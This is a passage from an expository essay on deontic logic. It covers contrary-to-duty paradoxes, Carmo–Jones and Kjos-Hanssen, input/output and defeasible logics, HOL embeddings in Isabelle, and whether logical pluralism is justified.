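| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 5(a) Possibility | The impossible proposition is never obligatory. |
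| 5(b) Relevance | Two propositions that agree on the worlds in a context are either both obligatory there or both not. |
| 5(c) Combination | Propositions that are obligatory in a context are jointly obligatory there, if they can all be true in it. |
| 5(d) Widening | If q is obligatory in context p, then p → q is obligatory in any wider context. |
| 5(e) Narrowing | If q is obligatory in a context, it remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is possible. |

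Each world w also has two sets of alternatives. The actual versions of w are the worlds still open given what is settled at w, and the potential versions also include worlds that were once open. These give two kinds of unconditional obligation:

- Actual obligation: Oₐq is true at w if q is obligatory in the context of w's actual versions and false at one or more of them.
- Primary obligation: Oₚq is true at w if q is obligatory in the context of w's potential versions and false at one or more of them.

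Suppose you have missed the last train to your neighbours but can still phone them. The actual versions of your world are all ¬h-worlds, while its potential versions include worlds where you go. Detachment then works as follows:

- By O(¬t|¬h), ¬t is obligatory in the context of all ¬h-worlds.
- Other facts may also be settled, such as the weather, so the actual versions may be only some of the ¬h-worlds. You could still keep quiet, so narrowing makes ¬t obligatory in this smaller context.
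- You could also still phone and say that you are coming, so ¬t is false at one of the actual versions, and Oₐ¬t is true.

The primary duty to go, Oₚh, remains true. It explains why you have something to apologise for, and it doesn't combine with Oₐ¬t into a duty to turn up unannounced. The fact that you aren't going detaches an obligation only once it is settled. Unlike □¬h in system E, a settled fact here doesn't change the potential obligations.

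### Kjos-Hanssen's objection

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found a problem with narrowing in a 1996 term paper supervised by Jones, later translated as *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016). Carmo and Jones responded in 2002 by weakening the combination condition, which had originally applied even to propositions that couldn't be true together. The table gives the weaker form. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020), Kjos-Hanssen then derived an equally bad result without using combination.

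Let b stand for "you burn down your neighbours' house", and suppose that every combination of h and b is possible.

- You ought to help: O(h|⊤).
- Narrowing gives O(h|h ∨ ¬b).
- Widening gives O((h ∨ ¬b) → h|⊤), which is equivalent to O(h ∨ b|⊤).
- Narrowing gives O(h ∨ b|¬h), because you could stay away and burn the house down.
- In the context ¬h, the propositions h ∨ b and b agree, so relevance gives O(b|¬h).

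So if you ought to help and don't, you ought to burn the house down. The third step resembles Ross's paradox, but here narrowing applies the weaker duty, to help or burn, in a context where only burning can satisfy it.

The argument also undoes the solution to Chisholm's puzzle. Replacing b with ¬t makes O(¬t|¬h) follow from O(h|⊤), so the third sentence is redundant again. Replacing b with t gives O(t|¬h), so after the last train has gone you have an actual duty to tell the neighbours that you are coming and another not to tell them. The derivation also works in the version of Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, because it includes relevance, widening and narrowing. The four sentences are still consistent in that version, so a consistency check alone would not reveal the problem.

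The original combination condition causes worse problems. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026), Kjos-Hanssen classified all the finite models of the 1997 system. Some have no obligations, and some have only trivial ones that nobody could violate. The rest have exactly one forbidden world, and the only duty is to avoid it. This is because if a duty excluded two worlds, violating it would make each of them obligatory on its own, and the original condition would then require you to be in both. Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in the proof assistant Lean.

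His proposed repair begins with a function that picks out the ideal worlds in each context. It allows two definitions of obligation. On the first, a proposition is obligatory if it is true at all the ideal worlds, as in system E. This fits widening but not narrowing, since "you help or you burn the house down" is obligatory only because of the worlds where you help. On the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true at the ideal worlds in the context and no others, which fits narrowing but not widening.

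Under the second definition, Chisholm's first two sentences cannot both be true in the ordinary case, where it is possible to go without telling anyone. If Oh is true, then all the worlds where you go are ideal, including those where you don't tell anyone. Kjos-Hanssen's condition for narrowing keeps those worlds ideal in the context h, so O(t|h) is false. The first definition is more promising, and it leads back towards a ranking, since one can call a world better if it is ideal in more contexts.

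Carmo and Jones revised their logic in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022), but Kjos-Hanssen found a smaller explosion in the revision. The explosion arises from relevance, narrowing and a further condition, 5(f), by which anything obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. In one example, James ought to get an A if his grade is A or B, and a C if it is C or D.

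- By relevance, "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts.
- By 5(f), "A or C" is obligatory if his grade is A, B, C or D.
- By narrowing, "A or C" is obligatory if his grade is B, C or D.
- By relevance, James ought to get a C if his grade is B, C or D.

The result is that he ought to get a C even though he could get a B. A ranking avoids this because B is the best of the three remaining grades. Narrowing should apply only if some of the ideal worlds remain in the smaller context, and here none do, because the ideal grade, the A, is no longer possible. The same restriction would block the derivation about burning the house. It would also limit detachment, since a settled fact might exclude all the worlds that were ideal when the rule applied.

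### Deciding questions in Åqvist's systems

Åqvist's systems E, F, F+(CM) and G are all decidable. Rozplokhas proved that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is co-NP-complete for each of them, as it is for propositional logic. The result for F was new, and the best previous upper bound was much higher.

The proof shrinks any countermodel by keeping a world where the formula fails, a witness for each false obligation in the formula, and enough better worlds to stop the wrong worlds from becoming best. The number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length. Finite models also simplify the constraints on the ranking, which only has to be free of cycles for F and transitive for F+(CM).

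A program can therefore turn the whole search for a countermodel into a problem in propositional logic, much as Nitpick does. Unlike Nitpick's size limit, the limit here comes from a theorem, so if the search finds no countermodel within that limit, the formula is valid.

To get a readable reason why a duty holds, one needs a proof system whose rules break a formula into its parts. A solver's failure to find a countermodel doesn't supply such a reason. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent built a proof system for E that works on several lists of formulas in parallel and always stops. A failed proof attempt yields a small countermodel. Later papers by Ciabattoni and colleagues extended the approach to the other logics in the family.

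Rules with exceptions may need a second ranking. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent agree that an adequate account would rank worlds by how normal they are as well as by how good they are. *Deontic Explanations* applies such an extension to a dispute between Austria and Germany, in which German law required road users to pay a toll but gave owners of German-registered cars a matching tax benefit. Most of those owners were German, and most other users were not. The logic implies that normally only the non-Germans had to pay, which the Court of Justice of the European Union held to be indirect discrimination. Parent continues the work on exceptions in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026).

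In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) take a more radical approach to detachment. They credit preference-based logics with an elegant treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations, but their own logic has no ranking. It lists conditional norms explicitly, and a norm yields an unconditional duty whenever its condition is true. Chisholm's set yields a duty to go and a prohibition on telling the neighbours, but no duty to tell them, because the logic has no deontic detachment. Validity is again co-NP-complete, and conflicting duties cause no explosion. To achieve this, they exclude obligations whose content is a conjunction or a disjunction, which also removes Ross's paradox. Their logic therefore can't directly express the traffic rule that requires low beams or fog lights.

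## Norms as rules that can be triggered and overridden

SDL and Åqvist's systems treat an obligation as a formula that is true or false at a world. Many philosophers deny that norms can be true or false. "Return books on time", for example, is an instruction rather than a description. In the 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that this creates a problem for logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so sentences without truth values shouldn't be able to appear in valid arguments. Yet "Keep your promises; this is one of your promises; so keep it" looks valid. Alf Ross, who also devised the puzzle about the letter, named this Jørgensen's dilemma.

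In 1999 David Makinson complained that deontic logicians accepted that norms are neither true nor false, but built systems that ignored this. He called rebuilding the subject without giving norms truth values a fundamental problem of deontic logic. One way to do this is to separate norms from statements about norms. "Return books on time" is a norm, while "under the library's rules, you owe a fine" is a statement about the rules, and is true or false. A logic can therefore keep the norms in a list, outside its language of formulas, and study which statements about the list are true. Makinson and Leendert van der Torre published such a logic, called input/output logic, in 2000.

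### Input/output logic

A norm in input/output logic is a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory given a. The condition comes first, unlike in O(x|a). Both a and x are ordinary propositional formulas, but the pair is not a formula. An output operation takes a set of facts A as input and computes what a list of norms N makes obligatory.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) defines the simplest operation, out₁, as out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))). Cn(X) is everything that follows from X in propositional logic, and N(B) is the set of obligations from every pair in N whose condition is in B. So out₁ derives what follows from the facts in A, triggers every norm whose condition is among the results, and adds whatever follows from the obligations.

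Suppose a library has three norms. If your book is late you ought to pay a fine, (l, f). If it is damaged you ought to pay the same fine, (d, f). If you pay a fine you ought to keep the receipt, (f, r). Makinson and van der Torre's four operations give different results for these norms:

| Operation | Extra rule | Obligations if the book is late (l) | Obligations if it is late or damaged (l ∨ d) |
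|---|---|---|---|
| out₁, simple-minded | none | f | none |
| out₂, basic | OR | f | f |
| out₃, reusable | CT | f and r | none |
| out₄, basic reusable | OR and CT | f and r | f and r |

If the librarian remembers only that something was wrong with the book, out₁ triggers nothing, because neither l nor d follows from l ∨ d. By contrast, out₂ returns the obligations that arise in every complete description of the world that fits the facts. With out₃, obligations go back into the input until they trigger nothing new, so the duty to pay triggers the duty to keep the receipt. The fourth operation, out₄, combines out₂ and out₃.

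Farjami and Pasetto (2026), in *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, define the same operations by rules for deriving new pairs from old ones. All four operations allow you to strengthen the condition of a norm, weaken its obligation, and combine two obligations that have the same condition. The operations differ only in whether they add these two rules:

- OR: from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x).
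- CT, or cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y).

Applying CT means reasoning as if people will do what they ought to do. This is sensible for someone who plans to pay the fine, but less so for someone who has refused.

None of the operations makes a fact obligatory merely because it is an input. If a library book is late, a fine becomes obligatory, but the lateness does not. Input/output logic has no counterpart to system E's theorem O(p|p), so it can make factual detachment its basic step. Makinson and van der Torre also studied variants that copy the input into the output. With this change, out₂ and out₄ reduce to classical logic, with each norm read as an ordinary conditional.

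The rule that an obligation can be weakened to anything it entails brings back Ross's inference from an obligation to mail the letter to an obligation to mail it or burn it. Parent and van der Torre have since developed versions of input/output logic without that rule.

### Constraints

Chisholm's norms are the pairs (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). Given ¬h, out₁ yields h and ¬t. The duty to help conflicts with the fact that you aren't helping, and combining h with ¬t gives the familiar duty to turn up unannounced. The result is worse under out₃, which reuses h as input alongside ¬h. The input is then contradictory and triggers every norm, so the output contains both t and ¬t, and therefore every formula.

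In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints, which are formulas that the output must be consistent with. For a broken duty, the constraints are usually the facts themselves. The procedure has three steps:

- Find every sublist of the norms whose output is consistent with the constraints.
- Keep only the maximal ones, to which you can't restore another norm without losing consistency.
- Compute the output of each.

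With ¬h as the constraint, any sublist containing (⊤, h) is ruled out because its output contains h, which contradicts the constraint. The only maximal sublist therefore consists of (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). Its output is ¬t, which is the right advice for someone who is staying at home.

Constrained output omits the duty to help, although you are still violating it and, as Steen notes, it remains in force in principle. A program that checks compliance therefore also needs the unconstrained output, which for out₁ contains h, so that it can compare h with the facts.

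Clashing norms can leave several maximal sublists. If you have promised to meet Jones and promised not to, one sublist contains the first promise and the other contains the second. Sceptical output contains only what follows from every sublist, so it includes neither duty. Credulous output contains whatever follows from at least one sublist, so it includes both duties but not their conjunction, and the conflict does not make everything obligatory. Duties unrelated to Jones follow from every sublist, so you still ought to visit Tom and hand him the letter, a conclusion that many conflict-tolerant logics fail to derive. Some versions also rank the norms and use only the best sublists, which would let a child's emergency override a lunch appointment.

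Searching for the sublists can be slow. In the worst case, Steen's basic procedure checks every subset of the norms, and 40 norms have more than a trillion subsets.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Legal rules often come with exceptions that somebody has stated separately. Guido Governatori and others developed defeasible deontic logic for such rules, building on Donald Nute's defeasible logic. It has three kinds of rule and a priority relation:

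- A strict rule gives a conclusion that nothing can override once its conditions are established. Definitions are typical examples.
- A defeasible rule gives a conclusion unless something defeats it.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one.
- The priority relation says which of two conflicting rules wins.

To derive an obligation defeasibly, you need a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. Every opposing rule must either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a higher-priority rule that supports the obligation. The derivation also fails if the opposite can be strictly proved.

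Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to erase personal data that they have processed unlawfully. It also says that this duty doesn't apply if the processing is necessary for legal claims. In simplified form, and with a court order added, the rules might be:

| Rule | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strict | A record about an identifiable customer is personal data. |
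| 2 | defeasible | If the company has processed personal data unlawfully, it ought to erase them. |
| 3 | defeater | If it needs the data for a legal claim, this blocks the duty to erase. |
| 4 | defeasible | If a court orders it to preserve the data, it ought not to erase them. |

Suppose the company has unlawfully processed a record about a customer. Rule 1 makes the record personal data, and rule 2 then requires the company to erase it. If the customer sues and the company needs the record for its defence, rule 3 blocks that duty. The company may now keep the record but doesn't have to, because rule 3 is a defeater and can't create a duty to keep it. If the court then orders the company to preserve the record, rule 4 creates that duty because it has priority over rule 2. Without that priority, the two rules would block each other.

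The priorities between rules have to come from outside the logic. Lawyers have maxims for setting them, such as preferring the more specific rule, the later one or the one from the higher authority, but the maxims can conflict, and someone then has to choose between them. Once the priorities are set, specialised engines can compute the conclusions quickly.

A separate device, the chain, expresses contrary-to-duty obligations by listing a duty and what to do if you violate it. An example is "Process data lawfully, or else erase them."

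### Default rules

John Horty's work begins with an objection to preference-based systems. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, presents this objection with Horty's example of three rules of etiquette: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers.

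Without the asparagus rule, the first rule should also cover meals with asparagus, since a rule that applied only when nothing else was known would be useless. Once we add the asparagus rule, the first rule should no longer cover those meals, but the napkin rule still should. System E can't do this because it doesn't let us strengthen the condition of the napkin rule without a further premise.

E also draws a conclusion that nobody wants. Let f stand for "you eat with your fingers" and a for "you are served asparagus". If O¬f and O(f|a) are both true, so is O¬a:

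- Suppose one of the best worlds has asparagus in it.
- By O¬f, you don't use your fingers there.
- This world is also one of the best asparagus worlds, so by O(f|a) you do use your fingers there, which is a contradiction.

So E can represent the exception only by making it obligatory that nobody serves you asparagus.

Horty's alternative uses default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. You may draw the conclusion if you have established the prerequisite and nothing you know rules out the justifications. Horty treats norms as defaults and lets a more specific norm override a more general one that conflicts with it. The asparagus rule therefore overrides the ban on eating with fingers, but the napkin rule still applies. Conflicts between defaults of equal priority produce several acceptable sets of conclusions,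 called extensions, much like the maximal sublists in constrained input/output logic.

Parent's reply to Horty keeps the preference models but adds a second ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A world that complies with a more specific, overriding obligation no longer counts as violating the general one, so eating asparagus with your fingers can be as good as having no asparagus and using cutlery. Parent proves that the deontic part of this system embeds faithfully in constrained input/output logic, so the two families are closer than their starting points suggest.

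Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, address how to write proofs when norms are unstable and information is incomplete. They consider the proof systems for input/output logic to be at an early stage. They use an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which you ought to return what you have borrowed unless it is a weapon and its owner has gone mad. In their system, each line of a proof carries two sets of formulas, one for what the premises must entail and one for what they must not. The line concluding that you ought to return the weapon would carry the condition that the premises don't entail that the owner is mad. If you later learn that the owner is mad, you can see from that line alone that its conclusion no longer holds.

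Their system derives credulous conclusions, which hold in at least one extension. They argue that sceptical reasoning would discard too many obligations. Adding another default therefore never removes a credulous conclusion, though adding a fact can. A legislator who wanted to remove a duty would have to write the exception into the original rule, since a separate conflicting rule would only add another extension.

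Engesser and Ciabattoni built their logic to help an agent choose what to do when its norms conflict and its beliefs may be wrong. A norm can depend on what agents believe or on whether another obligation exists. Each norm has a weight, and the best decision minimises the total weight of the violations. Suppose a company wrongly believes that it processed some data lawfully. The best decision given its beliefs may be to keep the data, while the best decision given the facts is to erase them. Engesser and Ciabattoni identify conditions under which the two decisions are the same, and conditions under which existing optimisation programs can find the best decision.

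Weights settle conflicts that would otherwise leave an agent stuck, but they also mean that enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Engesser and Ciabattoni call this a sort of utilitarian perspective. Someone who thinks no number of late library books could justify a theft would have to choose the weights very carefully.

### What this means for a shared prover

Consequence in HOL is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Constrained output is not monotonic, as Chisholm's norms show under constrained out₃. Given no facts, they make it obligatory to tell the neighbours you are coming, but adding the fact ¬h removes this obligation. A translation therefore can't represent the norms and facts as HOL premises and the obligations as their HOL consequences. Translations of defeasible deontic logic and default logic face the same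 obstacle. The unconstrained operations avoid it because extra facts can only add to their output. The entailment relation of Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also avoids it because it is classical. In that logic, new facts change which decision is best.

Putting the facts inside the statement to be proved avoids the obstacle. "Given no facts, these norms make t obligatory" remains true after you learn ¬h. "Given ¬h, these norms make t obligatory" is a different statement, and it is false. HOL can express both, and since it can quantify over sets, it can also define the maximal sublists. The drawbacks are that each new fact creates a new problem for the prover and that proofs must often establish that something does not follow.

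Input/output logic is also difficult to embed because it has a procedure where other logics have truth conditions, which Benzmüller and colleagues identify as the main challenge. *I/O Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018), an early paper on out₁, shows how easily a translation can go wrong. Benzmüller and Parent first translated "a entails x" as the HOL implication a → x. They tested this on norms of the same form as the library's (l, f) and (d, f). Given only l ∨ d, out₁ should not yield f, but the translated formula was valid in HOL.

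This happened because the translation turned each formula of the object logic into a single truth value. Since there are only two truth values, l ∨ d has the same value as l or the same value as d in any interpretation. In HOL it is then the same proposition as that disjunct, so one of the norms applies. Benzmüller and Parent repaired the translation by making each formula a function from worlds to truth values and defining entailment as implication at every world. Nitpick then quickly found a countermodel with two worlds, one where only l is true and one where only d is true. Their version of out₁ was still an approximation, since it considered the consequences of at most three triggered obligations at a time.

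Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2019), in a later paper also called *I/O Logic in HOL*, embedded out₂ and out₄ by way of modal logic. Each norm (a, x) becomes the formula a → □x. An obligation y is in out₂(N, A) if it passes two tests:

- □y follows from the translated norms and the facts in the modal logic K, which is SDL without axiom D.
- y follows from the obligations in the list when all the norms are triggered at once.

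The logic for out₄ is KT, which adds the axiom □p → p. Under this axiom, every obligation counts as fulfilled and can therefore trigger further norms. Both embeddings have been proved faithful for finite lists of norms and facts.

A test of out₂ involves two drunk drivers, Paul and Ali. Both have a duty to drive carefully and a duty not to harm a child, but a child runs out only in front of Paul. The provers show that Paul has a duty to stay where he is, since he is unfit to drive carefully, and that he has broken the duty to drive carefully. For Ali, Nitpick finds a countermodel to the claim that he has harmed a child, so the recorded facts don't establish that he has.

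This translation doesn't work for out₁ or out₃, because modal logic derives □f from l ∨ d, l → □f and d → □f by considering the two cases, and out₁ and out₃ are meant to exclude that inference. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) later gave another way to reduce questions about these two operations to classical logic.

*Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami 2020) uses algebra to join the modal and norm-based traditions in a single framework. Its operations need not combine separate obligations into a joint one. When they don't, Chisholm's norms can yield both t and ¬t given ¬h without yielding everything else. *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (De Domenico, Farjami et al. 2024) then shows how to characterise output operations themselves as modal operators, which replaces the procedure with conditions expressible in HOL.

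Farjami and Pasetto use that result to embed all four operations. Let S(a) be the strongest proposition that is obligatory in situation a, so that x is obligatory in a whenever S(a) entails x. The conditions on S are:

| Operation | Conditions on S |
|---|---|
| out₁ | If a entails b, then S(a) entails S(b) |
| out₂ | As for out₁, and S(a ∨ b) is equivalent to S(a) ∨ S(b) |
| out₃ | As for out₁, and S(a) entails S(a ∧ S(a)) |
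| out₄ | All of these |

Of the many operators that satisfy these conditions and respect a given list of norms, the output operation is the one that yields the fewest obligations. HOL can express this definition directly because it allows quantification over operators. Farjami and Pasetto derived the rules for each operation in Isabelle/HOL and used Nitpick to confirm that OR fails for out₃.

Their paper also contains the first HOL embedding of constrained output. In Isabelle they proved that (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t) form the only maximal sublist given ¬h, and that ¬t is therefore obligatory. The proof assumes that this sublist's output is consistent with ¬h and that the full list's output is consistent with h. Neither assumption can be a theorem of the embedding, although both are obvious on paper, because HOL allows interpretations in which, for example, h is true at every world, which makes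 ¬h a contradiction. A person therefore has to supply the consistency claims for each set of norms and facts, and an error in one may make the conclusion wrong.

This embedding has no priorities between norms, so it can't yet represent a rule that overrides another because it is more specific or comes from a higher authority. Farjami and Pasetto mention defeasible deontic logic only as an alternative approach to exceptions and conflicts. In *Correspondence and Inverse Correspondence for Input/Output Logic and Region-Based Theories of Space* (2024), De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues expect the algebraic approach to let existing provers handle more logics and to make the provers more efficient.

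Another limitation is that a prover can only check whether a particular obligation follows, while people often want to know all their obligations. Steen points out that an agent in a new situation would have to guess likely obligations and test them one by one, and might miss an important one. His specialised program instead computes a finite list of formulas from which all the obligations follow.

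## Whether the lack of a standard supports logical pluralism

Deontic logicians have not settled on a system in the 75 years since von Wright's paper. Some people who build reasoning tools conclude that their tools shouldn't either, a position they call logical pluralism. Philosophers use the same term for a claim about which logics are correct, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Four claims about deontic logics

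- Many deontic systems exist.
- Legal and moral language leaves its logical form open. This claim concerns the meaning of texts.
- Different logics suit different tasks. This claim concerns usefulness.
- More than one logic is correct. This claim concerns truth.

Nobody disputes that many systems exist, but this proves little by itself, since all of them could be wrong.

To support the claim about meaning, Steen and Fuenmayor argue that ordinary sentences contain too little information to determine a formula. Many sentences are ambiguous, and readers fill gaps with background knowledge. In rules, even how to formalize the connectives is uncertain. The "if" in Chisholm's second sentence might be a material conditional, inside or outside the scope of O, or part of a conditional operator, as in O(t|h).

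Much of the uncertainty in legal language has nothing to do with logic, though. If a company must erase data without delay, someone has to decide what counts as a delay, whichever deontic logic the company uses. This problem is known as open texture. Benzmüller and colleagues discuss it in the paper that introduced LogiKEy, their method for building theories of norms in layers on top of HOL, and accept that LogiKEy doesn't remove it.

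Even where the logical form is open, it doesn't follow that several readings are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* makes this point with the word "heap". If one person defines a heap as more than 10 items and another as more than 13, we needn't call both definitions correct. Both might be wrong, because they add a precision the word lacks, or the right number might depend on the context. Similarly, a statute might leave its logical form open until a court chooses one, and then only that reading is right in that court's jurisdiction.

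Input/output logic is a good example of different logics suiting different tasks. Constrained output suits someone who has broken a rule and wants to know what to do next, while an inspector looking for violations needs unconstrained output. The two operations don't conflict because they are used to answer different questions.

Beall and Restall (2000) defend the claim about truth in *Logical Pluralism*. They begin with the principle, which most logicians accept, that a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every case where the premises are true. They then argue that there are several equally good ways to say what a case is. For example, the argument "the ball is red, so the ball is coloured" is valid if cases are possible worlds, because nothing could be red without being coloured. It is invalid if cases are the models of first-order logic, because it has the form "a is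 F, so a is G". Beall and Restall think that both answers are right and that debating which is really logic adds nothing. They treat classical, intuitionistic and relevant logic the same way, although in relevant logic a contradiction does not imply everything.

This argument probably does not apply to SDL and system E. Both use classical logic for "and", "or" and "not", and both define validity as truth at every world of every model. They differ in how O is interpreted. This difference is closer to the pluralism of Rudolf Carnap, who held that people may build whatever logic they like if they state their methods clearly. *Logical Pluralism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts Carnap's view that logics differ because their languages differ with Beall and Restall's claim that several logics capture one shared notion of consequence.

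If O means different things in SDL and E, their users don't disagree unless both groups claim their logic captures the "ought" in a particular statute. Similarly, the philosopher Hartry Field says that Rutherford's theory of the electron contradicted Thomson's even if the two men meant different things by "electron".

Beall and Restall also hold that there is only one true logic of metaphysical necessity and possibility. Wyatt (2004) argues in *What are Beall and Restall pluralists about?* that this view is incompatible with their pluralism. Whether or not she is right, someone can be a pluralist about what follows from what without being a pluralist about "ought".

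Another objection to pluralism is particularly awkward in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Read, who imagines two equally good accounts of validity and a conclusion that follows from a known truth on only one of them. Read thinks we should accept the conclusion, so the account that yields it takes precedence. Systems F and G differ in this way over the traffic law on headlights, since only G implies that you must switch on the fog lights if your low beams have failed. If both logics are correct and the rules are in force, then you must switch them on, so accepting both logics amounts to accepting G. Some pluralists reply that the standard of validity varies with the context, but a driver in fog would still need to know which standard applies.

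People who build reasoning tools don't need to claim that more than one deontic logic is correct. Steen and Fuenmayor rely on the variety of systems and the openness of legal language. Benzmüller and colleagues argue on practical grounds that users should be able to choose a deontic logic that suits their needs, because the search for the most suitable one will remain open for quite some time. Someone who believes that there is exactly one correct deontic logic, and that nobody has found it yet, has as much reason as a pluralist to want a tool that can compare the candidates.

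### The moving-target argument

Steen and Fuenmayor's case for a shared prover has four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Deontic logics are moving targets. | The people who use the tools want to change logics, and not only the people who invent logics. |
| A good prover for each logic costs too much. | Estimates of the work required, including for short and simple provers. |
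| HOL provers already exist and keep improving. | Improvements on translated deontic problems, as well as on classical ones. |
| Translations are cheap and faithful. | The time taken to find and verify each translation, as well as its length. |

The history of deontic logic supports the first premise well, at least for researchers. Steen and Fuenmayor describe a cat-and-mouse game in which logicians design systems to avoid known paradoxes and others find new counterexamples. Carmo and Jones's long exchange with Kjos-Hanssen is one example. Outside research, the target may move more slowly. Steen and Fuenmayor mention SPINdle, a prover for defeasible logic that several projects on norms have used. A company that is content with defeasible logic does not have to keep up with new systems.

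The work needed to build a prover depends on the logic. Jens Otten wrote a prover for first-order modal logics, including SDL, that Benzmüller and colleagues call lean but powerful. Logics that are further from well-studied families probably need more work. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) say in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that generative AI may eventually help people build a dedicated proof assistant for a complex logic. If AI systems could write a reliable prover for any new logic in a day, this premise would be much weaker. Someone would still have to check that the new prover was sound, whereas Isabelle's kernel has been used for decades.

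An annual competition records the progress of HOL provers. Steen and Fuenmayor put the TPTP library at about 25,000 problems from more than 50 fields, but it has traditionally covered classical logic. Benzmüller and colleagues cite an independent study that found Leo-III to be the most widely applicable prover available at the time, but the study left out deontic logics. Benzmüller and colleagues also knew of no other prover for first-order dyadic deontic logic that they could compare with their own.

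System E is the best example of a translation that takes little work, since its definition in Isabelle is about 30 lines long. Changing it takes even less work. When Benzmüller and colleagues added the assumption that the betterness relation is transitive, Isabelle proved that the inference about the fog lights holds. Nitpick then found a model where the inference holds without transitivity, so the two aren't equivalent.

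Adding a new kind of logic is harder. Benzmüller and colleagues call representing deontic logics in HOL an art, and require a proof that each new representation is faithful. Constrained output, for example, was 25 years old before anyone published an HOL embedding of it. Even a successful translation may be of limited use. When a student embedded a logic of action and time, Isabelle's model finders didn't respond, because they searched only finite models and the logic has only infinite ones.

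The premises make a good case for a shared prover in research, where people compare many related logics, but they don't support pluralism about truth. The argument also depends on the lack of a standard. If everyone agreed on one deontic logic, the logic to be implemented would stop changing, and a dedicated prover might be worth the effort of building.

### Whether one richer logic could replace the choice

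Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto use the phrase "logical imperialism" for treating one logic as the unquestioned basis of large formal libraries. They complain that this makes other logics harder to use, discourages people from asking what would change under a different logic, and hides assumptions. Their example is that some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0, which makes it a theorem that some number equals 1/0. They grant that the convention is useful, since it lets a program rewrite (x + y)/z as x/z + y/z without first checking that z isn't zero. But they worry that later users, including AI systems, will mistake the convention for a neutral mathematical fact.

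They also concede that a large library must eventually commit to a foundation. The same would apply to a large library of laws. If one team encoded tax law in system G and another encoded benefits law in defeasible logic, nobody could check whether the two encodings were consistent without first deciding how to combine the logics.

One could respond by looking for a single logic rich enough to make the choice unnecessary. The philosopher Edward Zalta has developed such a foundation for mathematics and metaphysics, called object theory. It distinguishes between exemplifying a property and encoding it. Real detectives exemplify the property of being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only encodes it. The theory also allows two properties to differ even if anything that has one must have the other, such as being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle.

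Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto have two replies. First, object theory's richness comes with substantial commitments, so researchers who reject some of them must work against the system. Second, object theory is a foundation, while LogiKEy is a method for studying the choice of logic. They point to Kirchner's earlier work, which embedded object theory in HOL. Working with Isabelle, Kirchner found that a known paradox had returned to the theory unnoticed, and the problem could then be corrected.

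The paradox is good evidence that it helps to examine a theory in another logic. It isn't evidence against having one foundation, since Zalta could use HOL to check his theory and still regard the corrected theory as the right one. The reply about commitments seems stronger, and it also applies to deontic logic. A rich deontic logic might include rankings, exceptions, priorities and time, but its users would still have to decide whether the ranking was transitive and which rules had priority. They would make those decisions when choosing premises instead of when choosing a logic, so the decisions would be easier to see but just as difficult.

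### Whether HOL is the same monism one level up

The LogiKEy paper raises a similar problem. It rejects a unique deontic logic for all applications but proposes HOL as a unique framework, and it asks what the difference is. It answers that HOL can represent a set of norms in many ways, only a few of which work well with the tools, so a method and proofs of faithfulness are necessary. This explains how to use the framework, but it doesn't really explain the difference.

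A better explanation is that a theorem in HOL can describe a deontic logic without committing us to it. For example, we can prove in HOL that a duty to kill the neighbours follows in SDL from the inconsistent version of Chisholm's rules. This theorem is true of SDL, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to kill the neighbours. The distinction between describing a logic and accepting it resembles the one between a statement about norms and a norm.

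The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Owen Griffiths and Alexander Paseau to using a single logic for reasoning about other logics. Suppose you use a weak logic without modus ponens for ordinary sentences, and classical logic for statements about those sentences. If "p" and "if p then q" are both true, it follows in classical logic that "q" is true. You can then drop the quotation marks and assert q, although the weak logic didn't allow that step. One reply is that the stronger logic may be safe for the limited language we use to talk about other logics, even if it isn't safe for everything. This reply works well for the embeddings, because they describe worlds, rankings and sets, which are ordinary mathematical objects. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto also say that they chose HOL for practical reasons and that another logic could replace it.

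HOL still affects which logics are easy to use. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, explain that embeddings reuse HOL's classical consequence relation by default. Non-monotonic logics are possible but often slow the tools down, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat every argument in their case study as a deduction and put anything doubtful in its premises. Someone who wants quick answers therefore has a reason to avoid logics with exceptions, whether or not exceptions suit the rules. HOL can also distort a logic directly, as it did in the first translation of out₁. A test exposed that mistake, but only because Benzmüller and Parent already knew what the answer should be.

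### Choosing a logic for its verdict

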